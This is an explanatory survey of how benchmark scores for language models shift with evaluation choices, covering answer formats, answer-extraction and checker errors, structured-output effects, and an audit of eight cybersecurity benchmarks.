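The way a multiple-choice question is presented can greatly change a model's score. In HELM, Liang and colleagues tested OPT (175B), an open model from Meta, on HellaSwag in three ways. With each option in a separate prompt and no solved examples, it scored 79.1%, which made it one of the most accurate models on that dataset. With a correction for each option's prior probability, it scored 54.8%. With all the options together in one prompt, after five solved examples, it scored 30.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

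The first and last setups differ in the number of examples as well as the formulation. The examples probably didn't cause the drop, though, because Liang and colleagues found elsewhere that models usually improve with at least one example. All six models in the comparison did best on HellaSwag when the options were presented separately and worst when they were presented together. This is understandable, since the dataset consists of unfinished texts and base models learn to continue text.

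On OpenBookQA, the best method depended on the model:

| Method on OpenBookQA | OPT (175B) | Anthropic-LM (52B) |
|---|---|---|
| Options separate | 44.6 | 44.4 |
| Options separate, prior-corrected | 58.6 | 55.8 |
| Options together | 30.9 | 69.6 |

These two models score about equally when the options are scored separately, but Anthropic-LM is almost 39 points ahead when the options are shown together. Anthropic-LM was the only one of the six models trained to follow instructions, which probably explains why it could use the lettered list. If each model gets its best method, the gap is 11 points. Liang and colleagues concluded that it is unclear in what sense using the same procedure for all models is fair.

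### Three versions of MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. MMLU is a collection of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the discrepancy to the code used to run the benchmark. At least three implementations were in use, and all of them showed the model the question, the lettered options and five solved examples.

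The benchmark's original code compares the probabilities of the four answer letters and takes the highest. HELM's code considers every possible next token, so if the most probable one is "Zygote", the model gets no credit, even if the correct letter is more probable than the other three. The leaderboard used the January 2023 version of LM Evaluation Harness, which used the hybrid form, scoring each option's letter and full text.

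| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by 7.8 points under the original code but loses to it by 3.9 under the old Harness. Falcon-40B moves from third place under the original code to first under the old Harness. Kendall's tau is 0.64 between the original code and the old Harness, compared with 0.86 between the original code and HELM.

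The three weakest models, by contrast, score barely above the 25% chance level when they have to pick a letter, but 33% to 35% when they are scored on the option texts. They had evidently learned some of the material without learning to answer with letters. A developer who tested such a model only with letters would conclude that it knew almost nothing.

The three prompts also differed slightly, for instance in whether they named the subject. That probably matters little here, because the original code and HELM used different prompts but agreed to within 2.4 points for every model. The large gaps appear where the evaluator scored the whole option instead of the letter.

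Hugging Face then moved the leaderboard to an updated Harness that matched the original code. It did not call any of the three methods the best. The original code gave the highest average score, but it restricts the model to four letters, which may help weak models too much.

### What HELM and OLMES standardised

Two later attempts to settle the matter made opposite choices. In 2024, HELM's maintainers adopted a single procedure for every model on their leaderboard, which Mai and Liang describe in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. Each model gets the lettered options and must write the letter of its answer, because companies such as Anthropic do not provide probabilities. Each model also receives the same five examples per subject and answers every test question in all 57 subjects, whereas earlier HELM leaderboards used only five subjects.

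Mai and Liang's scores for 25 models were mostly close to the developers' own figures, with differences between −5.0 and +1.8 points. Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences despite the five examples, so they added "Answer with only a single letter" to its prompt. Without that line, the leaderboard would have measured how readily Claude 3 imitates a format, but the line also gives Claude 3 an instruction that the other models lack.

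Gu and colleagues instead run every model on both the multiple-choice and the cloze formulation and keep the better score. They developed this rule for base models, which vary widely in whether they can answer with letters. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions, the weakest eight of their 15 models scored near chance with letters but clearly above it with cloze. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with cloze. They also tested OLMo-7B-0424 throughout its training. On MMLU, it scored at chance with letters until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already rising. Later in training, it scored higher with letters.

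The OLMES rule avoids penalising a model for a format it hasn't learned, but scores listed side by side can then come from different tests. In the OLMES results, Llama 2 13B scores 67.3 on ARC-Challenge with the multiple-choice formulation, and Llama 2 7B scores 54.2 with the cloze formulation. Part of that 13-point gap comes from the larger model's ability to use the list of options. Gu and colleagues mark the multiple-choice scores, so readers can see which formulation each score comes from.

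Most published scores don't specify the answer format. Gu and colleagues found Llama 3 8B listed at 60.2% on the Open LLM Leaderboard and 78.6% in Meta's documentation. Both were labeled "25-shot ARC-Challenge", meaning that the prompt included 25 solved examples, but the first was a cloze score and the second a multiple-choice score.

### Should the model see the other options?

Borchmann (2025), in *ARC ‘Challenge’ Is Not That Challenging*, argues that evaluators should nearly always show the answer options together because some questions depend on comparing them. For example, "puppy" is the right answer to "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" if the other animals are a chicken and a lizard, but not if they are a horse and an elephant. By his count, 21% of the questions in ARC-Easy and 31% of those in ARC-Challenge are hard to answer without the alternatives.

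On ARC-Challenge, the eight open models he tested scored between 55% and 67% when they saw each answer option separately, and between 82% and 95% when they saw all the options together. Their ranking also changed, with Mixtral 8x7B falling from third to seventh and Qwen 2.5 32B rising from seventh to third. For Mistral Large, the gap between the "Easy" and "Challenge" datasets shrank from 18 points to 3. Most of the apparent difficulty of ARC-Challenge for strong models therefore came from showing the options separately.

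Scores on other benchmarks also rose when models could see the answer options. Llama 3.1 70B went from 48% to 89% on OpenBookQA, and from 52% to 76% on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. Qwen 2.5 72B went from 47% to 96% on OpenBookQA, exceeding the human baseline of 92%. The human test-takers had seen the options, so the earlier comparisons with models that had not were unfair to the models.

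The comparison questions can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 32B gained 35 points on ARC-Challenge, more than the share of such questions. Part of the gain presumably comes from no longer penalising the correct option for its wording. The options may also give the answer away. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) cites earlier experiments in which models did well on multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question. Borchmann accepts that a visible list makes such clues easier to exploit and that the order of the options can sway a model, but he thinks the benefits outweigh these problems.

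He keeps separate scoring for datasets such as HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a text, and sees no reason to drop it for plain yes/no questions. That fits HELM's HellaSwag result. Other developers' reports rarely gave their procedure, so he had to infer it by rerunning their tests both ways. His results suggest that the Llama developers switched procedures between Llama 2 and Llama 3 without announcing it, and that part of the reported progress on ARC-Challenge therefore reflects the change in procedure.

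### Reading what the model wrote

When a model writes out its answer, an evaluator has to find that answer in the text. Molfese and colleagues measured how well evaluators do this, using eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three multiple-choice datasets: ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions. They tested four prompt settings, which gave no format instruction, asked for step-by-step reasoning, required a fixed form such as "Answer: C", or included five solved examples.

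The researchers then read the answers in three ways. Pattern matching searches the text for phrases like "The answer is C". Log-likelihood scoring takes the most probable letter after "Answer:" instead of searching the text. The third method uses xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers, which comes in an 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama and a 500-million-parameter version based on Qwen.

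For comparison, four people read 1,000 of the MMLU-Redux outputs and noted which option each model had chosen, or that it had given no valid answer. The table reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, multiplied by 100. The last row shows how well the human readers agreed with one another.

| Method | No format instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed form | Five examples |
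|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Log-likelihood scoring | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder-Llama | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Qwen | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Human readers | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

People could read the answers almost equally well in every setting, but every automatic method got worse when the models wrote freely. Log-likelihood scoring did worst, because the most probable letter at the start is often not the one the model chooses after writing a paragraph. The difference can be large, as in the 41 points that Berriche and colleagues found for Gemma-4. Log-likelihood scoring has no entry for step-by-step reasoning because it can't be used when the model is meant to reason before answering.

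These reading errors affect the comparison between prompts. The next table shows the average accuracy of the eight models on MMLU-Redux.

| | No format instruction | Step-by-step reasoning | Fixed form | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | 57.8 | 57.6 | 57.7 | 60.3 |
| Log-likelihood scoring | 58.3 | – | 57.8 | 60.5 |
| xFinder | 59.7 | 60.3 | 58.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs that pattern matching could not read (%) | 5.5 | 8.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

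Step-by-step reasoning scored 2.3 points higher than the fixed form when xFinder extracted the answers, but no higher when pattern matching did. Pattern matching failed to extract the answer from 8.2% of the reasoned outputs, which hid the models' improvement.

The benefit of reasoning also depended on the subject. Measured with xFinder, step-by-step reasoning scored 47.2% on science and mathematics questions, and the fixed form scored 43.6%. Both scored 55.0% on humanities questions, probably because those questions mostly require recall. Pattern matching gave a different result for the humanities too, with reasoning 2.1 points behind the fixed form. Longer answers had diminishing returns overall. On MMLU-Redux, increasing the text before the answer from about a hundred characters to about a thousand added 0.6 points.

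Model-based extraction can return an answer when the output contains no valid one. Molfese and colleagues built 2,000 test cases in which the output either reasons towards one option and then names another, or argues for several options at once. Both kinds should be labelled "no valid answer". xFinder-Llama correctly labelled 1.9% of the first kind and 10.9% of the second, and xFinder-Qwen less than 1% of each. Given deliberately ambiguous outputs, the extractors often returned a letter anyway. The letters from xFinder-Llama were correct in 68% to 90% of cases, apparently because it was answering the questions itself.

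Molfese and colleagues suggest that the models' true science scores may be even higher than xFinder's figures. Their error analysis gives some reason to doubt this, since xFinder's typical mistake was to assign an answer to an invalid output, which tends to raise scores. They tested only small models, only in English, and cut outputs off at 512 tokens, though they expect larger models to behave similarly.

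### Does a fixed format make models reason worse?

An evaluator who wants answers that a program can read can require a strict format, often JSON with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The evaluator can ask for the format in the prompt or enforce it through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether requiring a strict format makes the answers worse.

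In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and found that stricter formats generally lowered scores on reasoning tasks. On the Last Letter task, which asks for the last letters of several words joined together, GPT-3.5 Turbo did especially badly in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON. All its outputs put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model answered before reasoning.

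The effect was smaller for the newer GPT-4o-mini when the software enforced the exact fields. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 94.6% in free text, 87.0% in JSON mode and 91.7% with enforced fields. On Last Letter, it scored higher with enforced fields, 86.1% against 83.1%. On classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, probably because it kept the models to the permitted labels.

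Some of the larger drops look like failures of the setup. When Tam and colleagues specified the JSON fields in the prompt, Claude 3 Haiku's GSM8K score fell from 87.0% to 23.4%, but about 60% of its JSON outputs on that dataset were also unparseable. Kurt disputed the whole finding in *Say What You Mean*, a reply from .txt, which has a commercial interest in the question because it sells software for structured output. An outside article, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024), finds the reply compelling and says it showed that the results for Llama 3 8B were mostly due to poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a language model as the answer parser. The article still concludes that structured output can hurt performance.

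Four studies from 2026 separate the causes better. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and compared free-form answers with answers in a requested format, with and without enforcement. The format had a statistically significant effect in 39 of 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and in 36 of those 39 the effect was already present when the format was only requested. On average, requesting a format lowered scores by 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no points when asked for a format.

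On the mathematics problems, Lee and colleagues' extraction rules kept missing correct answers wrapped in format markup. These extraction errors made the formats look more harmful than they were, so the researchers switched to a model grader for that dataset.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, compared JSON with a control prompt that asked for the same content (the known values, the approach, the checked steps) in ordinary prose. On the hardest problems of the MATH dataset the results were:

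| Model | Short prompt, step by step | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Fan argues that formatting uses up capacity, so it harms only models already near the limit of their capacity. But Haiku started out as accurate as Sonnet, so the drop in accuracy is the only evidence that Haiku was near that limit. Fan also reports that Haiku's loss came largely from outputs that hit the token limit before reaching the answer.

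That probably explains why Lee and colleagues saw no loss for the same Haiku model on mathematics. Their JSON had only a reasoning field and an answer field, while Fan's required a long list of items and so used more of the output limit. GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for the capacity explanation, because its 28-point loss remained when Fan quadrupled the limit and no output was cut off. Fan also found that Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, but the difference is seven questions out of 133.

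Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a mathematical argument that enforcement can't be the culprit if the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same. Blocking tokens removes some of the probability and spreads it over the tokens that remain:

P(correct answer, enforced) = P(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is the share of probability that the model gives to permitted tokens at one step along the correct answer. Z is at most 1, so dividing by it never lowers the result. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to the correct number, 0.1 to other numbers and 0.3 to words. If only numbers are allowed, the correct one rises to 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. In tests on ten open models, enforcing the constraint without changing the prompt generally matched or improved the unconstrained scores. Scores improved by up to 17.4% when the constraint also excluded impossible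 answers, such as anything other than four letters on a four-word Last Letter question.

The proof covers only the final answer, after the reasoning is finished. Nguyen and colleagues' analysis shows that a format that also governs the reasoning can help or hurt, and in their experiments too, reasoning inside JSON was often worse than reasoning freely. In a benchmark, telling the software that the answer has four letters, or is a whole number below 1,000, also gives the model information about the answer, just as showing it the options does, so the score isn't comparable with one from a free answer.

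*Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) found that enforcing JSON output lowered scores, while only asking for it made little difference or helped. On 200 GSM8K problems, with five runs each, enforcement lowered scores by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. This contradicts the main finding of Lee and colleagues, although GSM8K is easy for current models, and Fan also found that requesting JSON there made little difference. The result is consistent with the proof if the grammar shaped the reasoning as well as the answer. Because the losses ranged from about 1 to 25 points, a single average penalty would be misleading for some models.

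The studies agree much more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason in free text and then put the answer into the required format. When Lee and colleagues did this with a second request to the model, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened significantly in 2. Fan recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's in a similar way. Letting models think in a hidden scratchpad before answering also helped in Lee and colleagues' tests, but it lowered accuracy in 11 of the 72 combinations. The second request roughly doubles the number of tokens, and the conversion can introduce mistakes, as Tam and colleagues saw with Llama 3 8B.

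## How can a correct answer score zero?

A model can reason freely and reach the right answer but still score zero because of a mistake in ending the output, cleaning it, finding the answer in it or comparing that answer with the reference. This zero looks the same as one for a wrong answer, so evaluators have often noticed the problem only when a score looked implausible.

### DROP in 2023

DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) asks questions about a passage that require steps such as counting or sorting. Hugging Face's 2023 *Open LLM Leaderboard* article on DROP reports that three weeks after the company added the task to its leaderboard, most models had an F1 below 10 out of 100. Models that did well on the leaderboard's other tasks should have done well on DROP too, but only a few did.

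The article follows one output through the scoring code. The reference answer was 10. The model wrote "10", then two line breaks, then the start of an invented passage: "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". Text normalisation went like this:

1. The code split the output at spaces, vertical bars and hyphens. A line break was not on that list, so "10", the line breaks and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece.
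2. It removed punctuation, including the colon.
3. It rewrote every piece that was a number as a decimal. The reference "10" became "10.0", but the piece containing both "10" and "Passage" was not a number, so it stayed as it was.
4. It removed articles and leftover whitespace, which finally separated "10" from "passage".

The output now contained the word "10", but the reference was "10.0". They shared no words, so a correct answer got an F1 of 0. Even without this bug, the extra words would have limited F1 to about 0.25.

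Those extra words had a separate cause. The evaluation software ended each output at the first full stop. Strong base models imitated the solved examples in the prompt by giving the answer, skipping a line and starting another question, so the output continued until that question reached a full stop. The better a model was at continuing the pattern, the more surplus text it produced and the lower its F1. The same rule cut off decimals, so 12.25 became "12." and no model got a decimal answer right. A team from Zeno, an evaluation tool, found both patterns by examining the outputs of five models.

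Hugging Face tried cutting the stored outputs at the first line break and scoring them again, and DROP scores then agreed well with the other tasks. But rescoring could not restore digits that were missing because generation had stopped at a full stop. In 10% of cases, the reference was a decimal and the output had the right beginning. Of the remaining outputs, 40% ended in a number that the full stop might have cut short. A proper correction therefore meant rerunning more than half of the examples, and the leaderboard's latest update had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP. The software also followed DROP's official code closely, so the benchmark needed a new evaluation procedure before any rerun. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote one.

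### Math-Verify in 2025

A later version of the same leaderboard included MATH-Hard, 1,324 of the most difficult problems in the MATH dataset. The prompt contained five solved examples, each ending with the words "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The evaluator extracted the answer from that wording, converted it to a symbolic expression and compared it with the reference. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists failures at all three steps, alongside the results from the replacement checker, Math-Verify.

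| Step | Model's answer | Old evaluator | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9" | Found nothing | 1/9 |
| Extraction | 5, in LaTeX's box command | Found nothing | 5 |
| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | The whole equation |
| Conversion | 100% | Found nothing | 1 |
| Comparison | 0.333333, reference 1/3 | Different | Equal |
| Comparison | k = 1, reference 1 | Different | Equal |

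Most of these are plain errors, but whether to accept 0.333333 is a matter of judgment. A mathematics teacher who asked for an exact value could reasonably mark it wrong.

Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models ever submitted to this version of the leaderboard. On average, each model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points, but the gains were very uneven, so the ranking changed. DeepSeek models nearly tripled their scores, because they usually put their answers in a box that the old evaluator could not parse, and Qwen models more than doubled theirs. Some models gained almost 90 points on the algebra subsets, where answers are often sets or matrices. Nvidia's AceMath models took over the top of the mathematics ranking, with Qwen derivatives just below them.

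The overall leaderboard combined several tasks, which diluted the effect. Its top four models kept their ranks, so anyone who looked only at them would not have noticed that one task had been badly mismeasured. The rest of the order shifted, and many models climbed 200 places or more.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

Math-Verify still misses some correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested it and two other rule-based checkers, using 8,000 model answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled each answer as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000 (Cohen's kappa 0.93). On answers from one strong reasoning model, all three checkers had a precision above 99%, so an answer they accepted was almost certainly correct. Their average recall was 86%, which means they rejected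 about one correct answer in seven. Equivalent forms can be hard to match, such as 90° written as 0.5π or 3 hours written as 180 minutes.

Recall also fell as the models got stronger, probably because only strong models solve the problems whose answers are complicated expressions. Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% for two reasoning models, well below its recall on the weaker models. This shrinks the measured differences between models. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of the problems and a weaker one 70%. If the checker recognises 92% of the strong model's correct answers and 98% of the weaker model's, the measured scores are 73.6% and 68.6%, and the gap falls from 10 points to 5.

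Small details of notation cause many of the rejections. *TinyV* (2025) gives two examples, which it classifies under formatting. In one, the reference has a space between the 2 and the x in f(x) = 2x and the answer doesn't. In the other, the reference is +∞ and the model answers ∞. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that one popular checker lost the exponent when it read a boxed a².

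A checker's settings matter as much as the choice of checker. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the answer checkers used in training models, cites an audit that gave four checker configurations the same set of rewritten answers, each certified as equivalent to its reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, and two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9%. Another audit cited in the review found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. That figure is a share of rejections, so it does not show what fraction of all correct answers a checker rejects. Rules occasionally accept wrong answers too. One procedure accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

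Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how much accuracy is lost when scoring rules fail to find a model's answer and how much is lost when they fail to match it to the reference. They tested 36 open models on 15 tasks, including DROP, and told each model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer. They then applied standard extraction and matching rules and compared the results with labels from a model grader, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 judgments. The table shows how much the rules changed accuracy, in percentage points.

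| Model | Task type | Total change | Answer not found | Answer found but not matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Free-form mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3 1B | Questions about a passage | −23.9 | −18.1 | −5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Questions about a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

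Gemma 3 27B followed the requested format on passage questions almost perfectly but still lost 28.7 points, because it often wrote a long answer after "Final answer:" and the overlap rule scored it as a mismatch. A better extraction rule would not help there. Llama 3 70B, by contrast, left the required ending out of more than 60% of its mathematics outputs. It lost 29 points rather than 60 because fewer than half of those outputs contained a correct answer. On multiple choice, the rules moved Qwen3 32B down almost 18 places among the 36 models, while Gemma 3 4B rose six, mostly because other models lost more.

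### An audit of eight benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues checked for these failures in cybersecurity, running ten models on eight benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open models and four specialised in cybersecurity. For each benchmark, they compared the documentation with the released code on nine settings, such as the prompt, the stop rule and the metric. Of the 72 benchmark-setting pairs, the documentation omitted 36 and contradicted the code on 8. They found 15 kinds of failure, with at least two in every benchmark.

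Several failures happened before the model had given an answer to score. RedSage-Bench, one of the eight benchmarks, ends an output at the first line break, the same rule that had seemed to fix DROP. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so the line break came before its answer, and it scored 0.0%. Without the rule, and with enough room to finish its reasoning, it scored 85.9%. An early cut-off is needed for a base model that won't stop writing, but a reasoning model needs room to reach its answer.

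SecEval allows five tokens per answer. The service used to run GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests and returned error messages. The evaluation code treated the messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D. By chance it found the right letter in a few, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

In a third benchmark, CyberMetric, the prompt specified the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stood for a letter. Gemma-4 repeated the placeholder on 404 of 500 questions, arguably following the prompt as written. Foundation-Sec, a specialised model, returned nothing on 490 and scored 1.0%, while the unaffected models had a median score of 91.9%. When the researchers removed the placeholder, all four affected models gave valid answers.

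Other failures arose only in how finished outputs were read. RedSage-Bench's code computes three scores from the same text, with no indication of which is official. Prefix match, unlike exact match, requires only that the output begin with the correct letter.

| Model | Exact match | Prefix match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 |
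| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 |

Primus-Merged usually gives the correct letter and then keeps writing, so it scores 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match. Foundation-Sec scores far higher than the three models below it in the table under exact match, but lower than all three under prefix match.

The audit also compared generative with log-likelihood scoring on the eight open models, which allowed both. On RedSage-Bench the median gap between the two was only 2.8 points, so the 41-point and 27-point gaps for Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 were exceptions. On MMLU-CS, the computer-security part of MMLU, no model did worse under log-likelihood scoring. Two got the same score both ways, Primus-Merged rose from 66% to 83%, and Qwen3.6, which had scored lower under log-likelihood scoring on RedSage-Bench, rose from 57% to 80%. The direction of the gap can therefore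 differ between benchmarks for the same model. MMLU-CS has only 100 questions, so the smaller differences there amount to a few answers.

### Leaving out unreadable answers

When the evaluator cannot find an answer, it has to decide whether the question still counts. Let n be the number of questions, v the number of readable answers and c the number of correct ones. Three rules are in use:

count as wrong: c / n

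leave out: c / v

pick an option at random: (c + (n − v) / k) / n on average, where k is the number of options

Suppose a model answers 1,000 ten-option questions, and 720 of its 900 readable answers are correct. The model scores 72.0% if the evaluator counts unreadable answers as wrong, 80.0% if it leaves them out, and about 73.0% if it replaces them with random picks.

The treatment of unreadable answers can change a score even more. In CTI-Bench, the model reads a description of a software vulnerability and names the category of weakness behind it. Most of Gemma-4's 1,000 outputs contained no category, and some were just one number repeated over and over. Only two were readable, and both were correct. The benchmark's released code leaves out unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0%, the best result of any model. If unreadable answers count as wrong, it scored 0.2%. Neither score is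 a good measure of the model's ability, since it got 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues ran it again under their own procedure.

AthenaBench, another of the eight, leaves out unreadable answers when it scores predictions of how severe a vulnerability is. That affected nine of the ten models. When the researchers kept those answers and gave them the worst possible score, the median drop was 55.9 points.

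Leaving out the questions a model fails on inflates its score, and more so if it fails mostly on the questions it finds hard. This can also make comparisons within one study misleading. *RegExtract* (2026), which tests prompting strategies for extracting information from chemical regulations, drops a document from a strategy's average when that strategy produces malformed output. The averages for two strategies can therefore cover different documents, and a strategy may look better because it failed on the hardest ones.

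*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves out answers its software can't read, and defends this with an inspection of 500 responses. The software could read 98.7% of them. The rest contained contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, or endless repetition, and the paper concludes that the models were at fault, not the software. That seems a better argument for counting these responses as wrong than for leaving them out. But because so few responses failed, the choice changes the overall average by little more than a point.

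*MMLU-Pro* (2024), a harder successor to MMLU, tries two search patterns and, if both fail, picks an option at random. This has the advantage of treating a model with an unreadable answer like a student who guesses. But a model that wrote only gibberish would still score about 10%, and scoring the same outputs twice can give different results unless the evaluator fixes the random choices. *ABCD* (2026) follows the same practice and reports that its main search pattern worked on more than 95% of outputs for most models, but on only about 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models.

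Recording why an answer is missing is useful under any scoring rule. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on mathematics, sorts outputs into correct answers, wrong answers, extraction failures, and hard failures such as crashes and timeouts. It counts both kinds of failure as incorrect in the headline accuracy. With those categories, GPT-5.4's SecEval result would have immediately shown up as 2,189 hard failures.

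### The same models under one procedure

Berriche and colleagues then reran all ten models under one standard procedure. They kept the questions and reference answers, gave the models clear format instructions and enough tokens, counted unreadable answers as wrong, and used GPT-5.4 to read and grade every output. The rank correlations below compare each benchmark's original ranking with the new one.

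| Benchmark | Average score, original | Average score, standard | Spearman's rho | Gemma-4's change in rank | Largest fall by any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 68.8 | 83.0 | −0.47 | +6 | −7 |
| SecEval | 39.3 | 71.4 | 0.03 | +7 | −5 |
| SECURE | 72.7 | 88.2 | 0.65 | +4 | −4 |
| CTI-Bench | 45.7 | 47.0 | 0.64 | +3 | −5 |
| AthenaBench | 48.0 | 58.3 | 0.42 | +7 | −5 |
| CyberMetric | 59.4 | 92.3 | 0.73 | +5 | −3 |
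| RedSage-Bench | 75.2 | 84.6 | 0.71 | +5 | −3 |
| SecBench | 59.8 | 81.9 | 0.50 | +6 | −4 |

Nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, the new ranking was closer to the reverse of the original than to the original, and all four cybersecurity models fell by three to seven places. A company that picked a specialised model from the original ranking might have chosen differently from the new one.

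Chance in question selection does not explain the shifts. The researchers resampled the questions 5,000 times, and every shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. They did not measure how much the scores would vary if the models answered the same questions again.

These rank shifts come from a study that regenerated the models' outputs. To separate the effect of the new outputs from that of the extraction method, the researchers applied one simple extraction rule to both the old and the new outputs. On AthenaBench, the resulting rankings had a correlation of only 0.34. Replacing the simple rule with GPT-5.4 on the new outputs left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.99. The new outputs had the larger effect on five of the eight benchmarks, but the extraction method did on SECURE.

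The standard procedure is also open to dispute. Its designers list four choices that others could reasonably have made differently: having a model read the answers, counting unreadable answers as wrong, giving no partial credit, and using generative instead of log-likelihood scoring. When the task was to name the hackers behind an attack, for example, giving partial credit for a related group raised scores by up to 30 points.

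GPT-5.4 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, which looks like a conflict of interest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the other nine models' answers on nearly all the tasks and agreed with 99.6% of the verdicts, so the choice of grader probably made little difference to the ranking. On 120 deliberately difficult cases, GPT-5.4's verdict was right 113 times.

Giving every model the same prompt is also open to objection because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what it can do. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends always scoring every model the same way but allows prompts to differ. By that standard, the shared grading is the strongest part of the audit's procedure, and whether the models should also share a prompt depends on the purpose of the comparison.

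### Should a badly formatted correct answer count as wrong?

People who count a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong point out that following instructions is part of the job. *ReFormBench* (2026), a test of how well models correct the format of their answers, gives the example of an extraction program that requires a fixed structure, for which a correct answer in the wrong structure may be useless. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests models on ordinary digital work, gives a run zero if the output violates the required format, regardless of its content.

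*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) also counts extraction failures as wrong on question-answering tests in English and Korean, because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions in the language of the test. But the researchers first improved their extraction rules for Korean, which brought failures below 15% for every model. They then read 160 of the remaining cases and found that none contained a valid final answer. By that stage, the rule was no longer penalizing correct answers for bad formatting, so their practice is less strict than their stated principle.

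The opposing view is that a mathematics score should measure only mathematical ability. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that following a format is an important ability but argue that it should not distort the measurement of unrelated ones such as factual knowledge. Lee and colleagues aim to measure reasoning independently of format. Berriche and colleagues checked their eight benchmarks and found that none was meant to test format compliance, although several specify a format in their prompts.

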